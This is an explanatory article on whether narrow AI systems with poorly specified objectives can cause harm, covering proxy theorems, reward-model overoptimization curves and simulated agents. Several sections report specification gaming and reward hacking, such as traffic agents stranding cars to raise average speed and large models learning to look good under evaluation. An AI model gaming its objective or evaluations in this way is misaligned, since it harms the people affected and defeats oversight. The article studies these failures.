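# Can less general AI systems be dangerous because of poorly specified goals?

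## What do "less general" and "poorly specified goal" mean?

AI developers give each system an objective, which is the quantity or instruction it pursues, such as a score to maximise or a written request. The objective can differ from the intended goal, which is what the designers or users wanted it to achieve. AI safety researchers have mostly studied what would happen if the two differed in a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Less general systems, which are competent in only one or a few domains, can also have wrong objectives, and researchers disagree about how much harm these systems could do.

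A route planner that minimises only travel time can't hold a conversation or play chess, but it will send lorries past a primary school to save forty seconds. If half the drivers in a city use it, a quiet street becomes a main road. The software does what its developers specified, but they also care about noise, air quality and children crossing the road, which the objective leaves out. It is hard to say whether a system like this could do serious harm, or whether it would be more dangerous if it could do other things as well, when "powerful AI" refers to several properties at once.

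### Breadth, skill, autonomy and reach

Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle competently. Skill is how well it performs within a given domain. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or checking it. Reach is what its outputs can change in the world, given its access, its authority and how widely people use it.

The clearest distinction is between how skilled a system is and how general it is. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grid that classifies artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work) and its precursors by depth of performance and by breadth. The performance levels run up to "superhuman", and each applies to both narrow and general systems. A version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized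 Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI, and marks superhuman general AI as not yet achieved. The 2023 framework rates autonomy on a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework treats autonomy as a matter of how people and the system interact, not as a condition for being general.

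The grid classes systems as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) found this distinction too coarse for forecasting a system's impact, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from G.0 to G.5 instead. A system at G.1 has mastered one task, such as a single game. A system at G.2 has mastered a family of related tasks, and one at G.3 has mastered several domains that call on different abilities. A system at G.5 has mastered the whole range of human cognitive work.

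They also grade "efficacy", which is close to reach. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings: a simulation that someone can reset, a setting where people read the output and decide what to do with it, or the physical world. A system with a small set of actions in the physical world gets E.3 out of 5, as does one with considerably more influence that acts only through people.

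Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 for generality, 4 out of 5 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy. They scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools for operating a computer, at G.3 for generality and 3 for both autonomy and efficacy. The less general system ranked higher on both of the other properties. These scores are their judgements, not measurements, but the ordering seems right because the car moves at speed among pedestrians.

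The efficacy score doesn't account for how many people use the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do note that building an agent into services with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy, and they say a better version could add scale of impact. Without it, a feed-ranking system (the software that decides which posts a social media user sees next) looks about as consequential as a chatbot talking to one person.

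Four familiar kinds of system stand roughly as follows:

| System | Generality | Skill in its domain | Autonomy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Beyond any human | Chooses every move; people start and stop the games | Almost none outside the game |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Beyond any human | Answers queries and stops | Indirect, through the scientists who use its predictions |
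| Feed-ranking system | One task, ordering posts | High at predicting what holds attention | High; nobody checks individual rankings | Very large, because so many people use it |
| Language-model agent, 2026 | Many domains | Uneven, expert in some | High on long computer tasks, if its operator allows it | Depends on its tools and permissions |

The language-model agent is the hardest to classify. The same model might draft emails for one customer and run servers for another. It is equally general in both jobs, but what it can affect is completely different.

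### A formula for breadth

The best-known attempt to define intelligence mathematically is really a definition of generality. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns that into a score:

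$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. It takes the whole history so far (observations, rewards and its own past actions) and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. It takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, since the environment fixes what earns reward.
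- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a ceiling of 1.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward stays under the ceiling.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore halves with every extra bit.
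- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the sum of all these weighted rewards, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. It also gives very low scores to systems that specialize in complex tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments existed, two simple ones of 3 bits each and chess at 20 bits. A perfect chess player that earns nothing in the simple environments scores $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A weak learner that earns 0.2 in each simple environment and nothing at chess scores 0.05, about 50,000 times as much.

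Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rate it as less intelligent than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation. This learner takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It ranks higher because it learns at least some regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue learns none outside chess.

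That is a reasonable verdict for a measure of general intelligence, but it would be a poor guide to danger, because the formula doesn't account for how much a system can affect or whether its reward matches what anybody wanted. A system could score close to zero and still run a power station. The ranking also depends on how the environments are weighted. If most of the weight went to chess, Deep Blue would win easily. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition. The test also can't be run directly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

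How a system becomes able to do many tasks also matters. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished a task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system for each task separately, from a generalisation-based approach, in which a system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training. He compared the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers have to adapt to each use. His examples of this approach included the agents that learned Go or StarCraft through enormous amounts of practice at those games. His example of the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word of a text and then achieved record results on other language tasks without being trained for them.

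Ngo thought of the task-based and generalisation-based approaches as two ends of a spectrum. For example, AlphaZero, a program for board games, trained by playing itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently, which could count as one task or two. He expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, as in driving, but to struggle with jobs like running a company, which depend on too much context for anyone to simulate. The distinction matters for safety because developers can list in advance what a task-based system does, but have to find out what a system that generalises does.

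### When a goal counts as poorly specified

Misspecification means that an objective differs from the intended goal from the moment someone sets it. This often happens because the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, such as the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Misalignment Risks* gives the example of a content moderation system whose objective is to remove flagged posts, when the intended goal is a safer and healthier online space. With this proxy, the system removes harmless posts and misses subtle violations.

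Sometimes the gap causes harm without the system doing anything clever, as with the lorries and the school. In other cases the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose the route planner's operator scores it on the average duration of completed trips. The planner could improve its score by giving directions so bad that drivers with long journeys give up. Whether it finds this strategy depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard it searches for options that score well. A planner that compares three sensible routes won't find it, but one that tries millions of variations and keeps whatever lowers the average might.

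A software bug is different from a misspecified objective. If the planner confuses miles with kilometres, the code fails to carry out the objective, and fixing the code solves the problem. Better code doesn't correct a misspecified objective, because the planner only becomes more effective at achieving the wrong thing.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes learned programs that competently pursue an unintended goal, which worked during training but fails in new situations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. The reward was correct, so rewriting it would not have helped, but more varied training levels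 might have.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a system to cause. It should be distinguished from harm caused by a poorly specified goal, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a more obedient system also obeys people with bad aims. They are writing about future AGI, but the same reasoning applies to a route planner, which can help a getaway driver just as it helps an ambulance driver.

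Narrow systems with misspecified goals fit awkwardly into some of the field's categories. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They define a "mistake" as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing it would, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The route planner has no representation of what its developers intended, so it is hard to say it causes harm knowingly, even though the paper uses the word very broadly. Its harm doesn't fit the definition of a mistake well either, because it comes from a steady policy over millions of journeys.

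This distinction affects how much testing can help. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their scope partly because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, makes severe harm from them much less likely. Testing should catch the confusion of miles with kilometres, but it is far less likely to catch a wrong objective if the testers score the system on that same objective.

### How serious the harm is

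Harm to individuals includes a lorry hitting a pedestrian on the planner's shortcut, or a scoring system passing over a patient. Harm to institutions means that an organisation can no longer do its job, as when the planner fills a hospital's approach roads with through traffic. Catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, and a route planner has no obvious way to cause it. The categories are harder to tell apart when a small harm falls on tens of millions of people, which wide reach makes possible.

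The kind of evidence available depends on how severe the harm is. Injuries and institutional failures leave records that people can study afterwards. For harms that would significantly damage humanity, the DeepMind paper notes that developers can't wait to observe a case before deciding what to do, so they have to rely more on arguments and models.

### Three uses of "narrow", and the focus on general systems

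People use "narrow AI" to describe narrow systems, narrow tasks and narrow training, but only a narrow system lacks other abilities. Stockfish is a narrow system because it has no ability outside chess. A firm that has a general language model sort invoices has set a narrow task, but the model can still write software. In narrow training, developers train a general model further on one kind of material, such as medical notes. The resulting model is better at medical notes and probably still general.

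Debate about AI risk has centred on general systems because breadth seems to give a system more ways to cause harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider highly specialised agents unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. CeSIA likewise expects a skilled but narrow system to do damage within its own domain, and attributes existential risk only to systems that combine high performance, generality and autonomy. The DeepMind paper focuses on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. This reasoning underlies proposals to build narrower AI, although Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI risk, doubts the notion of general intelligence itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's claim is plausible for a chess engine but less convincing for a feed-ranking system, which performs a single task that affects news, advertising and politics.

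The dispute is about whether less general systems fall inside the threat range, the range of abilities within which a system can do serious harm. The answer depends partly on how one expects AI to develop. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that the classic scenarios often involve a massive jump in a single system's abilities. He found it at least as natural to picture generality, independence and planning horizons growing gradually. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then arrive in a world already full of very capable systems of varying breadth, some of them transformative themselves. Garfinkel found this somewhat reassuring because, he argued, if developers can't reliably get systems to do what they want, relatively competent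 systems should fail in visible and survivable ways before anyone builds one whose failure would not be survivable.

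## How does a wrong objective turn into harm, and where does generality enter?

An incomplete objective becomes harmful when a system can score better at the expense of something the objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that if a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The outcome can be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. For the route planner, noise outside the school is one of these variables, and the planner will choose a route that saves a second, however much noise it adds there.

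Russell's "often" matters because an omitted variable only changes if it is linked to something in the objective. Changing the colour of the lorries, for example, would not help the planner meet its objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says the claim is likely true when a system maximises a quantity, and so pushes that quantity to unusual values, but doubtful when the quantity only has to reach a plausible value. A planner that has to get each lorry to its destination within an hour might never need to use the street past the school.

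Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is a weaker objection, because uncertainty only gives a system a reason to be careful about things that affect its objective. A planner that isn't sure whether the school street is clear may avoid it because of the possible delay, but it will send the lorries through once it has good traffic data.

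### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this pattern into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world, $s$, as a list of $L$ attributes that a person values. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The attributes can't all rise together because they share a resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can fall to.

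The person can't list everything they value, so they give the system a proxy utility that covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if it has none. The model doesn't depend on how the system finds these changes, so the system could be a simple program or a superintelligence.

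Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the system could not have reached its final state.

Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster, since the floor might be perfectly tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

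- For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anything pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor, so that things become very bad before it gets there.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level, if the floor is low enough for that level. The compactness condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a system could optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

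Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this takes up:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero, the compactness condition holds under some further technical assumptions. As the system increases the proxy attributes, further increases become worth less to the person, while the attributes it reduces to achieve them become worth more.

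### Ten units of output and safety

Suppose a factory divides ten units of resources between output, $x$, and safety, $y$. The owners value both, and the true value of a split is $\ln x + \ln y$. The logarithms give diminishing returns and make the loss grow without limit as safety approaches zero. The system running the factory has the objective $\ln x$, which omits safety. It starts from an even split, which has the highest true value.

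| Units the system can move | Output / safety | Proxy, $\ln x$ | True value, $\ln x + \ln y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 7 / 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 4.9 | 9.9 / 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 4.99 | 9.99 / 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| No limit | Approaches 10 / 0 | Approaches 2.30 | Falls without bound |

The objective is wrong in the same way in every row, but the damage depends on the system's reach, which is how many units it can move. Most of the damage comes at the end, when moving the last tenth of a unit raises the proxy by only 0.01 but destroys true value without limit.

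The calculation doesn't depend on generality. The system only needs to be able to move resources from safety to output, and unrelated abilities wouldn't change the figures. Outside limits do affect the result. If an inspector stopped safety from falling below 3 units, even a system with unlimited reach would stop at 7 units of output and 3 of safety, with a true value of 3.04.

The effect also depends on the starting point. If the factory began with 2 units of output and 8 of safety, its true value would be 2.77. Moving three units from safety to output would raise this to 3.22, and moving more would lower it. Owners who judged the system by those first three units would conclude that its objective was fine.

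Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a content recommendation example. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The feed starts out chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. The system then optimizes a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

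Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The best possible feed has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The feed that maximises the proxy has revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is modest in this example because the resource limit squares each attribute, so pushing one below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The harm from an incomplete objective therefore depends a lot on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

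*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The meta-review was more positive than negative, but raised doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Those doubts seem fair, because few systems can optimise without limit and the theorem doesn't show at what point a real one starts to do harm. One reviewer's rough summary of the theorem was that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. That makes the result sound less surprising, but the theorem also shows that optimising an incomplete proxy leads into the bad region whichever attributes the designer leaves out.

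### Two ways to limit the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the system must keep every omitted attribute at its current level. If the proxy matches the person's true utility when those attributes are held constant, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the factory, the system would then do nothing, because all ten units are in use and output can grow only if safety falls. If there were spare resources, it could safely turn them into output. The remedy is difficult to apply because the system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

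The other remedy is to let the person check the system at regular intervals, then either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Checks alone guarantee nothing, because between them the system might, for a trivial gain, ruin an attribute that the proxy omits. In the worst case, the person therefore does best to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an attribute in the proxy. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Utility is sure to rise for a while, as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to update the proxy in time and doesn't interfere with the updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated updates lead to the best possible state if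 the system accepts them and leaves the omitted attributes unchanged.

One remedy restricts what the system can affect, and the other restricts how far it can go before someone checks. Neither makes the system less general. Both would work just as well on a system with a single skill, and perhaps better, because it is easier to list what such a system can affect.

### How much optimisation is too much

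The theorem describes systems that optimise as far as they can, but developers can stop earlier. To know when to stop, they need to know how performance changes during optimisation. Goodhart's law is a general warning: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

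Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Measuring its errors precisely would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used those scores to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

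They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates change the language model itself so that its answers score higher. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{KL}$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. The gold score followed these curves:

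$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimisation cancels them, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that would raise the proxy score but produce worse answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

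Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Random error in the proxy wouldn't necessarily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so the true score rises less than the proxy score, but it still rises on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation takes the system into situations in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, if longer answers were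 always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues see a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a proxy that rewards length has left out something that matters.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger one to over-optimise sooner, but both peaked at almost the same distance and exploited the proxy by almost the same amount. Since the larger model was better overall, this is some evidence that the harm comes from optimisation pressure rather than the system's initial capability. However, they tested only two sizes and warn that they may have missed a trend.

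Later studies have mostly confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which a high proxy score matches real quality early in training but later stops doing so in unfamiliar cases. It adds that large models rarely collapse completely and instead become good at appearing to do well under evaluation, which is harder to notice.

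Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original results, which gave no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. They derived an estimate of the best achievable gain over the original model:

$$\text{gain} \sim \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, more optimisation does not increase the achievable gain and risks making things worse. Extra data raises that limit very slowly. According to the formula, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

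Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish sharply.

All of these results are limited because they use another AI model in place of human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any difference between what people choose when they rate answers and what they actually want. The real peak could come earlier than the measured one.

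### Sudden failures in narrow agents

Language models are fairly general, so the curves don't directly show whether a narrow system can go wrong in the same way. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents that each did one job in a simulation: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes or playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified objectives for these jobs and trained agents of different abilities on them.

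Some objectives included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Others replaced a consideration with something that only sounds equivalent, such as high average speed instead of short journeys. Still others measured the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues increased "optimization power", which they define as the range of strategies an agent can effectively search. They mainly enlarged the agent's neural network, but in some tests they trained it for longer or gave it finer control over its actions or better information. More powerful agents tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. The true score fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly, as agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

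The clearest example is a simulation of cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The intended goal was a short average journey time, but the objective was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left people stuck on the slip road.

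Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true objective included political cost, and the public may resent restrictions imposed before many people fall ill. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the cost of treatment. A patient who struggles to pay might call that a failure, but many others would be glad of the lower risk. The traffic results are therefore stronger evidence than the total count of five failures.

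A misspecified objective didn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so pursuing the proxy happened to serve the true objective too. However, some agents found a bug that left the plane stationary at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

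Developers can't reliably identify dangerous proxies by checking how well they correlate with the intended goal. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including several where more powerful agents did harm. They also tested automatic detectors, which compared each new agent's behaviour with that of a smaller agent already known to be acceptable. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

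These agents became more harmful without becoming more general. The traffic controller with the larger network still only controlled traffic. The experiments were simulations, which limited what the agents could affect, so they show how a narrow system can go wrong but not how much damage it could do. They also give a reason to doubt Garfinkel's hope that failures will be visible and survivable before they become serious. A developer who tested only smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong with the traffic controller. The failure would have been survivable on a single slip road, but perhaps not if the developer had installed the larger network across a whole country at once.

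It isn't obvious why Gao and colleagues found smooth curves where Pan and colleagues found sudden drops. One possible reason is that best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers the language model could already give, so the selection shifts gradually. A larger traffic network, by contrast, can carry out a strategy that a smaller one never finds, and once that strategy is available, it always scores higher on the objective.

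### What generality adds

One way generality can make things worse, then, is by giving a system more options, some of which may affect things a narrow system can't. We can extend the factory example to show when this matters by adding a third good, $z$, such as clean water. Fifteen units start out divided 5/5/5, so the true value is $\ln x + \ln y + \ln z = 4.83$. The objective is still $\ln x$.

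A narrow system that can move 4.9 units, and can take them only from safety, lowers the true value to 1.60. A more general system can take from both safety and water. If it can still move only 4.9 units in total, the worst it can do is take them all from one of the two, which also leaves 1.60. Taking half from each does much less damage and leaves 4.16. But if it can take 4.9 units from each, the value falls to −1.91. In this example, the more general system can do more harm only if it can move more units in total.

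In practice, breadth often increases the total. A route planner can only choose roads, but an agent that can also write software and send emails might improve average journey times by editing the traffic data or persuading a council to close a crossing. Gao and colleagues left out cases where a system manipulates its proxy because they judged their models too weak to do it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

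Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that competence makes a wrong objective dangerous. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system brings them about. They compare a system that acts without information about its surroundings with one that competently pursues an arbitrary goal. The first is useless but harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between the performance levels of these two systems.

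Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change to the code accepted, but a superintelligent agent maximising an imperfect score could do enormous damage. They argue that, in complex environments, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent. They also argue that limiting capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. This resembles the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves, where moderate optimisation does better than none or too much.

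Marklund and colleagues have in mind superintelligent systems, which would be better than people in virtually every domain. But the capability in their model is knowing the environment well enough to choose the policy that scores best, and a system could have that capability in only one domain. They also define catastrophe relative to the designer's own preferences and starting point, so a catastrophe in a small enough domain could be much less serious than harm to a whole society. In a power grid, a catastrophe in this sense could also harm a whole society, because so much else depends on electricity.

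Generality could also reduce the harm. A system with broad knowledge of people might work out that the factory's owners never meant to give up safety altogether, which a program that represents the factory as two numbers cannot do. But this knowledge would help only if it changed what the system pursued. It would make no difference in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the system raises the proxy regardless of what it knows about its owners.

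## How could a system good at only one thing be deadly?

In the factory example, a system with one skill could do unlimited damage if it could move enough resources. The example doesn't explain how a system that is weak at everything else would get that much influence. Stuart Armstrong addressed this question in three posts in August 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk and related subjects. He thought general systems were the most worrying, but he suspected that people were overestimating the chance that anyone would build one and neglecting powerful specialized systems.

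### Is generality the best route to power?

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the first of the posts, Armstrong questioned the common assumption that a good way to achieve a goal in one domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. His main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence from the start and repeatedly fallen short of their own expectations. Meanwhile, programs had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars that could do little else had learned to drive on cluttered roads. Armstrong argued that anyone who believed in general intelligence in 1956 should have become less confident since.

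Armstrong also doubted that people are very general. We solve many problems when they come in a form that suits us, but we would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program will do. Organisations and people with computers can handle more, though they have their own blind spots. He wondered whether the difficulty of generalising caused all these weaknesses.

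Mathematical results called "no free lunch" theorems seem to support him, because they show that no system a computer could run will perform well in every environment. Armstrong didn't put much weight on them, since a system only needs to do well in most environments, but he asked what would follow if a stronger theorem ruled that out too. One commenter replied that the theorems treat every possible world as equally likely, and that the obstacle disappears if simpler worlds are more likely. Someone else pointed out a much smaller problem than the one Armstrong had in mind, which is that computers can only approximate the ideal version of this assumption, so a real system would still do badly in a few rare worlds.

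The historical evidence has also weakened since 2014. *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* points out that GPT-2 set its records on language tasks by beating models built specifically for those tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, makes a similar point about people, who have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, though neither animal can do what the other does.

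But Armstrong's warning doesn't depend on general intelligence being especially difficult to achieve. As another commenter pointed out, a reasonable chance of encountering a dangerous narrow system before a dangerous general one would be enough.

### Power as a product of three scores

Armstrong added a small model to show how a specialized system could have an advantage. In the model, each system has scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. Each also has an effort level, which is the time and resources needed to build it, and a power level, which is how it compares with other systems.

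Armstrong defined power as the product of the three scores because of an argument from evolution by Wei Dai, another writer on the site. Armstrong took it to imply that a more general being would overpower one with very low intelligence of any one kind. Multiplying the scores reflects this because a score near zero greatly lowers the product.

Armstrong then asked readers to imagine that three quite different systems take equal effort to build. The table shows their power. The last two columns replace his assumption with the assumption that every point takes the same effort in any domain.

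| System | Scores (social, spatial, scientific) | Power | Total points | Power of a balanced system with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Two moderate strengths | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 45 | 3,375 |
| Specialist | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 110 | About 49,300 |

If the three systems really take equal effort, a developer who wants power should build the specialist. Its social score is ten times the generalist's, which multiplies its power by 10. Its other two scores are half the generalist's, which divides its power by 4. Overall, it has 2.5 times as much power as the generalist.

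If every point is equally hard to add, a developer can get more power from a balanced system than from a specialist. With 30 points, a developer could build a system at (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000, or a specialist at (20, 5, 5), with a power of 500. For any fixed total, the product is largest when the three scores are equal. A balanced system with the same 110-point total as Armstrong's specialist would have about twenty times its power.

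Armstrong offered two reasons why a specialist might be easier to build than its total score suggests. High social intelligence might not be very difficult to build, but it might depend on a delicate balance that adding spatial intelligence would upset. It might also be easier for a system to improve itself repeatedly within a narrow domain. Both are possible, but he gave no evidence for either. The model shows only that generality could be useful and still not be worth the effort of building it. It can't show which kind of system is easier to build, because Armstrong invented the scores.

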